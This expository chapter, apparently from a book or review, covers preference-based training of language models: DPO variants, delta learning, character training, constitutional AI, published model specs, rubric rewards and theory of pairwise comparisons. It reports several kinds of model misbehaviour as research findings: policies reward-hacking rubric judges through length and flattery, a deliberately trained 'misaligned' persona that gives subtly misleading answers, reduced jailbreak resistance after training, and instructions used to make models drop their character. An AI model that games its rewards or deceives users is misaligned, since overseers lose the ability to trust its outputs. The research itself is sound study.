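Other variants change how the loss treats ordinary pairs. A long response can have a large log ratio because of tiny changes to many tokens, so the length-normalised version divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. This also changes the scale of β, so for a 200-token response, a β of 5 in the normalised loss is equivalent to 0.025 in the original. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. ORPO also has no reference model, and adds a penalty for the rejected response to the usual fine-tuning loss.

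Another group of variants deals with unreliable marks. Most pairs have only one verdict, and the model fits it best by predicting it with 100% probability, which requires an infinite gap. Conservative DPO assumes a certain share of the marks are wrong, while identity preference optimisation aims for a finite gap. Online DPO instead addresses outdated data by generating new pairs from the current model during training. Those pairs then need marking, which usually requires bringing back a judge. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

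### Two weak examples can improve a stronger model

The strongest evidence for learning from contrast comes from pairs in which neither response is worth imitating. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues hypothesize that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, which they call the "delta", can be enough to improve a model.

The researchers first took a public preference dataset and removed all the responses from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard. They then trained two Llama models on the remainder in two ways, by imitating the chosen responses and by using DPO on the pairs. The averages over eight benchmarks were:

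| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation and DPO used the same chosen responses. Imitation lowered the models' quality towards that of the weaker writers, while DPO improved it slightly. The loss from imitation was much larger than the gain from DPO, so this is better evidence that weak examples can be used safely than that they can improve a model much.

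A toy experiment separated the two effects more clearly. The researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include some. They generated responses with exact numbers of headings and trained copies of the model on them:

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
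| Imitate responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised its average to 81.1 headings, although no response in the data had more than three. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses made it write fewer headings. Reversing the preference also lowered the average, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the difference in headings must have caused the increase.

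This is the best evidence that contrast can take a model beyond its examples, but it also exposes a weakness. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, and nobody wants 81 headings. The pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many would be too many, since someone who wanted four and someone who wanted forty could both have marked three as better than two.

### Matching a much more expensive recipe

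The researchers then tested the hypothesis on general assistant training. They started from the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B and used about 265,000 of the prompts that its developers had used for preference training. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B generated the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated the rejected one, with no judge evaluating either.

Over 11 benchmarks, the average rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tulu 3 preference data. The researchers chose their best run from several settings and five random seeds, as the Tulu 3 developers had also done, so the 0.4-point difference is too small to favor either recipe. But writing the chosen responses took only about 6% of the original computation, and the new recipe avoided roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o marking.

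Even responses from very weak models helped. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below the model being trained, but training that model to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to those of a 0.5B model still raised its score by 2.1 points. The method also worked on another starting model, raising OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using OLMo's own preference data.

Labeling pairs by model size was crude but usable. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a slightly lower average (62.9) than training on the size-based labels.

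The researchers next built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the models' responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once they were about as good as the trained model's own. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than training to imitate the 72B model's responses.

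Two pairings made the model worse, even though the chosen responses were better than the rejected ones. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that all of these responses were far better than the trained model's own, so training pushed it away from rejected responses it would have benefited from imitating.

### Why it works and when to stop

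A simple mathematical model explains how two poor teachers can help a better student. The task is to sort points into two classes, and each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The smaller the angle between a classifier's arrow and the correct one, the more accurate it is. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves the student's arrow along

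(better teacher's arrow) − (worse teacher's arrow).

The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so the difference between the two teachers points partly in that direction, even if both are poor. The rest comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, those mistakes are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little damage at first. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the researchers calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

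However, the improvement lasts only for a limited amount of training. In this example, when the number of dimensions is very large, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and then falls. If training continued indefinitely, the student's arrow would point along the difference itself, and its accuracy would be about 57%, lower than either teacher's. These figures don't carry over to DPO, because the loss in this model has no weight w to slow training down. But the model that wrote 81 headings has the same problem. In both cases the data provides only a direction, so the developer has to decide how far training should go, through β, the number of training steps or tests on held-back tasks.

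The contrast also includes any unwanted but consistent differences between the models that wrote the responses. The best Qwen recipe made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 when it was trained on the original preference data. The likely cause is that the 3B model, which wrote the chosen responses, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones, so the pairs favored the less resistant model.

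### Later tests of the hypothesis

Developers have since used the idea in full-scale training. Lambert reports that the teams behind two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently picked Qwen 3 32B to generate the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B to generate the rejected ones.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the test to a reasoning model, Nemotron 8B. They compared two sets of pairs for mathematics problems. In the first, DeepSeek R1 wrote both solutions, and a program checked the answers so that the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect. In the second, the chosen solution came from a weak 7B model and the rejected one from a 3B model, and nobody checked the answers. DPO gave similar gains with both sets, although training Nemotron to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse. When they used stronger models for the chosen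 solutions, results in mathematics hardly changed, but results in science and programming kept improving.

They also had one model write all the solutions and paired them in every combination of right and wrong. Training on a preference for correct solutions over incorrect ones gave the best result, raising the mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Every other combination also helped, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. This is plausible, since a well-organised solution can still contain a mistake. But if reversed labels also help, some of the gain may come from extra training on mathematics in general. Reversing the labels did remove the gain in the earlier experiments with bold headings, and in another where Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its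 own responses to a smaller model's.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset with responses from many models, scored by a judge model, and made new versions with the same prompts but responses from only one larger and one smaller model. They trained six small models on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With responses from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B, three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less. Responses from other pairs of models, including the 32B and 0.6B models used to make Olmo 3's data, worked only slightly better. For a seventh model, OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised performance by 4.8 points, while the datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

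Their explanation is that two fixed writers differ in style as well as quality. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a fraction p of the larger model's responses and a fraction q of the smaller model's. A program that looks only at this feature can then pick the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q|/2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. With many writers, one that often uses bullet points wins some comparisons and loses others, so bullet points predict the winner less reliably. Curci and colleagues found that adding more writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the lost improvement for most of the models they trained.

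This result conflicts with the earlier one on OLMo 2 7B, where a single pair of writers matched the original data. The two studies used different starting models and mostly different writers, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflict. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which training a stronger model to prefer a 7B search model's responses over those of its 3B version did not improve it. Both responses were wrong in most of the pairs, so a model's size may be a poor guide to whether its response is correct. The hypothesis has held up as a claim about what is possible, but a developer using it as a recipe would need to test each new pair of writers.

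### Good and bad examples of a character

Training on the contrast between good and bad responses seems especially suitable for traits such as warmth or dry humour, which are easier to show with examples than to score. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open method for giving an assistant a chosen personality. AI companies also do this, but have not released the details.

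The researchers first wrote a constitution for each of 11 personalities, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous constitution, for example, the assistant says it isn't afraid to tease gently. The other personalities were sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and concerned above all with the good of humanity) and misaligned (secretly harmful). The researchers trained each personality into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

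For each prompt, the researchers gave a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, the constitution and instructions to act it out, and used its reply as the chosen response. The model to be trained answered the same prompt without the constitution, and its reply became the rejected response. Nobody had to compare the two, because the label depended only on how each response was produced. Some prompts came from a general dataset, and the researchers generated others to bring out the traits in each constitution. They then trained the model mostly on the contrast between responses, using DPO with β = 0.1 and a per-token KL penalty, and added a small imitation term for stability, which keeps the chosen responses likely.

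In a second stage, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography describing its beliefs and values, and generated 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these texts to teach it details of the character that were missing from the constitution. This stage used only imitation, but the examples came from a model already trained on the contrast between good and bad responses.

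To measure the result without relying on a model's description of itself, the researchers gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then read the reply and guessed which trait the model had chosen. After 25,000 such trials with about 150 traits, the researchers ranked the traits by how often each model chose them. Before training, the average correlation between the rankings of the three models, which came from different companies, was 0.44. After training with the loving constitution, it was 0.87, meaning the models had come to prefer largely the same traits. Training also suppressed the opposites of the traits in the constitutions, even when the constitutions didn't mention those opposites.

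### How firmly the character held

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters. They added eight different instructions to 500 new prompts, such as one telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then had to identify the personality from the reply. Models that had only received the constitution as a prompt often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, preserved the personality much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the classifier identified the personalities of the trained models most reliably, and the second stage of training made them easier still to identify.

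In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary style, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". The earlier reply gave it a strong cue to continue in the same style. The classifier's results, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were:

| Model | After DPO only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

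So most of the effect came from DPO, but training on the model's own reflections made the character noticeably more stable. A judge model also rated the fully trained versions more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. It rated them more coherent than models given only a prompt in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but just 57% for Gemma, which was already good at playing a character on request.

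The loving and flourishing versions mostly kept their scores on five standard benchmarks. The one clear exception was Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness, which fell from 54.7% to below 48% in both versions. The misaligned versions lost more, which is probably intentional, since their constitution calls for subtly misleading answers.

Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence may be circular because models did the judging. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen responses and later judged traits and coherence, so it may have scored replies that resembled its own more highly. Human raters would make the results more convincing. The main comparisons are with prompts, steering and the first stage alone, so they do not show how much the rejected responses contributed beyond simple imitation of the teacher.

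All three models were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from newer and larger ones. With the best constitution, Gemma 4 31B rose from near the bottom of the scale to near its prompted teacher's level on all three main test sets. Qwen 3.5 9B did much worse, and on one of the sets no constitution raised it far above its starting score. Gemma 4 12B came close to its teacher despite being not much larger than the Qwen model, so the difference may be due more to model family than to size.

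## The case for letting written principles and checkable standards decide

When a labeller prefers response A about the blue sky to response B, the dataset records only that A won. The labeller may have liked its mention of red light, its extra sentence or its friendlier tone, but the data used to train the model doesn't show which. Supporters of written standards want people to write down what makes a response good, or to have a program check for it. Comparisons would then be used, if at all, only to train the model to meet that standard.

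A written standard is also easier to inspect, because anyone can read a page of principles and object to one of them. *Constitutional AI* points out that human preference training usually takes tens of thousands of labels, and that outsiders learn little from them even when they are published, because nobody can summarise their combined effect.

### Objections to preferences as the standard

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate problems that better practice could fix, such as careless labelling, from problems they consider fundamental. The fundamental ones include that people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, that a confident answer can mislead them, and that a single reward model can't represent people who disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer blunt criticism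 and 40% prefer it gentle. A reward model that fits their choices scores blunt answers higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 0.1, a policy that started out blunt half the time would end up blunt 98% of the time. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should combine human feedback with other safeguards.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using human preferences as the target of training. People form preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking leaves out most of what they mean by words like "kind" or "fair". Some values also have no common scale, so a person may be unable to rank two options and yet not consider them equally good. A single score can't represent this, because it must place one option higher or make the two equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should meet standards that suit its social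 role and are agreed by the people it affects. Preferences would still be useful as evidence of what those standards should be.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that the standards should mostly be prohibitions. He claims that no finite list can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on who is asking, what they know and how tone, detail and accuracy interact, whereas errors are separate and checkable. Each prohibition rules out some responses, and adding another never brings them back, so with enough prohibitions almost any remaining response should be acceptable. As evidence, he cites work in which penalising wrong mathematical solutions, without rewarding right ones, matched the performance of standard reinforcement learning. The model already gave right answers some probability, which rose as the probability of wrong answers fell.

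Cheng offers no new experiments, and he accepts that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone. But factual accuracy, which he considers checkable, is also hard to check. The rule "Do not contradict established facts" is short, but enforcing it requires knowing the facts. An assistant that always answers "I don't know" would also break very few prohibitions.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

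Anthropic's method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will often comply with harmful requests. In the published example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The developers then tell the model to critique its reply, identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the reply to remove the problem. The revision advises against the idea and mentions the neighbour's privacy. The developers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 provocative prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

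In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. Another model, the feedback model, reads both along with a randomly chosen principle and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A 80%, the reward model's loss for a score gap g is

loss = −0.8 · log σ(g) − 0.2 · log σ(−g).

The loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.8, which means a gap of log 4, or 1.39. If the label recorded only a win, training would keep widening the gap. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it usually became almost certain of its choice, so the developers limited its labels to between 40% and 60%. This limit caps the target gap at 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

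The developers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual. The principles therefore influence the policy through the comparisons used to train the reward model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive.

However, the test favoured the new assistant. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless, but the older assistant had learned from labels that rewarded evasiveness. Some of the improvement therefore came from changing the goal. A supporter of the method could answer that this is an advantage, because changing the goal required new principles but no new human labels for harmlessness.

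Other results make it less clear how much the exact text of the principles matters. Using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores of the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without writing a critique first. Models trained for too long became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, though the only evidence for this came from reading samples.

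Cheng describes the constitution as mainly about what to avoid and credits this for its success. But one of its principles is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give, which is a vague, positive standard.

### Published behaviour specifications

Companies now publish much longer documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so a few hard rules override developers and users, while users can change defaults such as tone. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions. Many of the worked examples compare a compliant response with a violation and give the reason for the difference. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response provides one, and the violation asks the user to justify the business ethically.

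OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. OpenAI does not disclose the training recipe there, and the Spec is written mainly for people. OpenAI says its models still fall short because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong thing, miss rare situations or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring this gap. The Spec also changes often, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company will post new versions on a dedicated website without announcing each one in a blog post.

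Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles and is addressed mainly to Claude, the company's model. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave and says all other training should be consistent with it. In *Claude’s new constitution*, the company explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. The constitution gives reasons for most of what it asks, because Anthropic thinks models apply rules given without reasons badly in situations nobody foresaw. Whether teaching reasons generalises better than giving examples is a separate empirical question. The constitution also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic warns that Claude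 may not always behave as the document describes.

These statements show that both companies use their documents in training, but not how much of a model's behaviour comes from the document, because neither company compares its model with one trained without it.

### Verifiable rewards

A program can check some standards without a judge. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests. Group relative policy optimisation compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt, so a policy that gets every attempt at a problem wrong learns nothing from that problem.

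*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that checking responses with a program only works when there is a correct answer to check against. A program can confirm that an explanation of the blue sky has at most two sentences, but not that a ten-year-old would understand it. A check on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds written criteria for the reasoning steps. It also describes one study in which combining programmatic checks with written criteria worked better than using either alone.

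### Rubric rewards and a medical example

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion. They had models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, usually based on a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

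Imagine two answers. Answer 1 is long and neatly formatted, works through the formula and recommends the full 780. Answer 2 recommends 150 in two plain sentences and explains that the correction should be partial to avoid overcorrection. Five criteria, adapted from the published rubric and using its training weights, give:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
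| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | 4.3 | 1.7/4.3 = 0.40 | 2.6/4.3 = 0.60 |

Suppose ten people without medical training compare the answers, and six prefer Answer 1 because it looks more thorough. A reward model fitted to their choices scores Answer 1 higher by log(6/4), or 0.41, so training makes the dangerous answer more likely. Ten doctors might well choose Answer 2, but their choices wouldn't show whether they objected to the dose or to the length. Scoring with the rubric shows the problem, and an answer with both the working and the safe dose would score 1.

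But the result depends on the weights. If the rubric's author had given the formula and the calculation 1.0 each, and the safe dose and the explanation 0.3 each, Answer 1 would have won 0.57 to 0.43. The score also doesn't reflect anything the rubric leaves out, so Answer 2 would still score 0.60 if it included a false claim about a drug interaction.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians:

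| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The knowledge in the reference answer added 7.8 points without any rubric, and the rubric added another 4.2 when both methods had the reference answer. HealthBench marks with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, the best rubric method had a smaller advantage over direct marks, at up to 7% in relative terms. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list of criteria applied to every prompt.

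### Writing the criteria from comparisons

The best source of criteria may be the comparisons themselves. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a model a prompt with the chosen and rejected responses, and ask it for criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are general principles, such as sound reasoning. The model then judges the pair using these criteria as a rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict disagrees with the original label. They train one model to write rubrics for new prompts and another to judge with them.

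The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1% over a range of tests, against 61.7% for the best judge of similar size. Most of those tests concern following explicit instructions, a task that suits a list of criteria. On the general human preferences in HelpSteer3, its lead was only 67.0% to 65.2%, and another team's 14-billion-parameter judge reached 74.8%.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies the same idea during reinforcement learning. Comparing pairs of responses as the policy changes reveals new faults and strengths, which become new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses comparisons to train both the model that writes the rubric and the one that applies it.

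In these methods, written criteria make the preferences easier to understand, but the preferences still determine which response counts as better. If labellers wrongly choose a dangerous medical answer, the OpenRubrics filter keeps rubrics that favour that answer and rejects those that would expose the error. Overruling the labels requires an outside authority, such as a physician or a known correct answer.

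### Checklists against preference reward models

The most direct test is *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A 72-billion-parameter model read an instruction and several responses of varying quality, then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways a response could fail. The same model scored two new responses on each question, with help from a program when a program could check the answer. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one in DPO training. The paper compared this method with having two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choose between pairs of responses, and with having the 72B model judge without a checklist.

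| Who chose the better response | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

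The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Checklists gave the best result on all three, although the gain on IFEval was negligible. Skywork did better on the last two tests, which use open-ended requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was clear. The paper's title therefore overstates the results. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same judge, and the version with checklists and programs scored higher on every test.

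Checklists were worse than Skywork at predicting which response people prefer. On a standard set of safety comparisons, they were right 71.4% of the time, against Skywork's 93.0%. They also needed a lot of computing time, about four days on eight high-end processors to mark responses to 130,000 instructions. In early runs, the model being trained sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct answer without irrelevant material.

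### Gaps, biased judges and matters of taste

Supporters of learned preferences reply that a rubric is another imperfect proxy for quality, which a policy can learn to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three frontier models score the responses on the same rubrics.

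With the weak judge, rewards kept rising while the frontier models' scores levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to the judge used in training, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weak judge often gave credit to responses that met only half of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. Gunjal and colleagues had also used the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training, so better judging might have improved their results.

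A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When frontier models compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original, they chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% went to checking truth or keeping bad content out.

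Mahmoud and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that a writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it might become misleading, bloated or subtly false. The imbalance therefore may not support Cheng's call for more prohibitions. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. When they removed the criteria about common mistakes from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, and they suspected that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Prohibitions probably work best for a small number of known dangers. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more of them would fix their rubrics. They also ran each training setup only once and used models as the final judges.

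Any model that applies a written standard adds its own biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, where the bias favors long answers, flattery and responses that vouch for their own quality. A policy can exploit this bias to raise its reward without improving its responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy never has the same target twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training.

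Taste and tone are harder to put into a rubric. OpenAI publishes a long list of explicit rules for its models, but doubts that such rules will capture everything important about how a model behaves. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without training on labellers' choices, did little better than chance at predicting which piece of creative writing they would prefer. A developer can add "is funny" to a rubric, but the judge still has to decide what is funny, and people's choices between two jokes are probably the best evidence of that.

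## What a set of comparisons determines and what it leaves open

A set of comparisons supports only some conclusions, even on a subject like humor, where people's choices between two jokes may be the best evidence of what is funny. Researchers have proved a series of theorems about which conclusions it supports. Most of these assume an unlimited number of comparisons, so when they show that comparisons can't settle a question, collecting more of the same kind won't help.

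### The missing zero point

In the most favourable case, a single labeller sees everything relevant, chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and compares every pair of responses many times. The win rates then determine all the scores, except for a constant added to every score, which cancels out of each comparison. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite a 2023 proof by Skalse and colleagues and point out that knowing the scores up to this constant is enough to determine the best policy.

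But the constant can be different for every prompt, so comparisons can't show whether the best response to a prompt is acceptable. A developer may want an assistant to admit that it can't help when none of its answers is good enough. That requires a threshold, which comparisons between answers don't provide. A score of 3 on a history question and 1 on a legal question also doesn't mean that the history answer is better.

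To remedy this, developers can ask labellers to rate responses individually or to mark both responses in a pair as invalid, as in the HelpSteer datasets. They can also include "I can't help with that" among the responses, so that labellers can mark an answer as worse than no answer.

### When scores can represent the comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of comparisons in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can represent the data if and only if each response has some positive number h(y) such that

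P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair that labellers compared. The score is then log h(y).

This condition is strict because the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. If labellers prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Labellers who choose A over C only 70% of the time break the condition, even though nothing about their choices is unreasonable.

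One way to meet the condition is to have two writers work independently. A "good" writer produces every chosen response, with probabilities p+, and a "bad" writer produces every rejected one, with probabilities p−. Neither sees what the other has written. Then P(y, y′) = p+(y) · p−(y′), and the ratio above becomes

[p+(y) / p−(y)] / [p+(y′) / p−(y′)].

So h(y) is p+(y)/p−(y), and the score is

r(y) = log[p+(y) / p−(y)].

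A weaker converse also holds. Whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit the data, some pair of independent writers would have produced the same win rates.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses one Qwen model to write all the chosen responses and a smaller one to write all the rejected responses, so its recipe meets the condition by design. Under the formula, the score learned from such data measures how much more likely the writer of the chosen responses is than the writer of the rejected ones to produce a given response. It therefore reflects quality only to the extent that the difference between the two writers is one of quality.

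### Long answers from a good writer

Suppose 90% of the good writer's answers and 30% of the bad writer's are long. Going by length alone, a long answer scores log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, and a short one scores log(0.1/0.7), or −1.95. The gap is 3.04, so when one answer is long and the other short, the long one wins 95% of the time.

Counting pairs gives the same result. The chosen answer is long and the rejected one short in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so when exactly one answer is long, it is chosen 63 times out of 66. A judge could pick the long answer in those pairs, guess on the rest and be right 80% of the time, much as a judge could use bullet points to identify the larger model's responses. High accuracy on held-back comparisons therefore does not prove that a reward model has learned anything except length.

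Length can also distort the scores of a judge that recognises good content. Suppose 90% of the good writer's answers and 30% of the bad writer's are correct, and that correctness is unrelated to length within each writer's answers. The log ratios for length and correctness then add. A long wrong answer scores 1.10 − 1.95 = −0.85, the same as a short correct answer. Perfectly estimated scores would still have this tie, because the comparisons train the judge to tell the two writers apart.

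Training a policy on these scores can exaggerate the difference. If the starting policy writes long answers half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes them 95% of the time, more often than the good writer does. At β = 0.1, it almost never writes a short one.

If a developer pairs only answers of equal length, length can't predict which answer wins. But the comparisons then contain no direct evidence about whether a long answer is better than a short one. To find out, the developer needs someone to read and compare long and short answers of otherwise similar quality.

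### What training finds when no scores fit

Pooled comparisons can break the Bradley–Terry assumption even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

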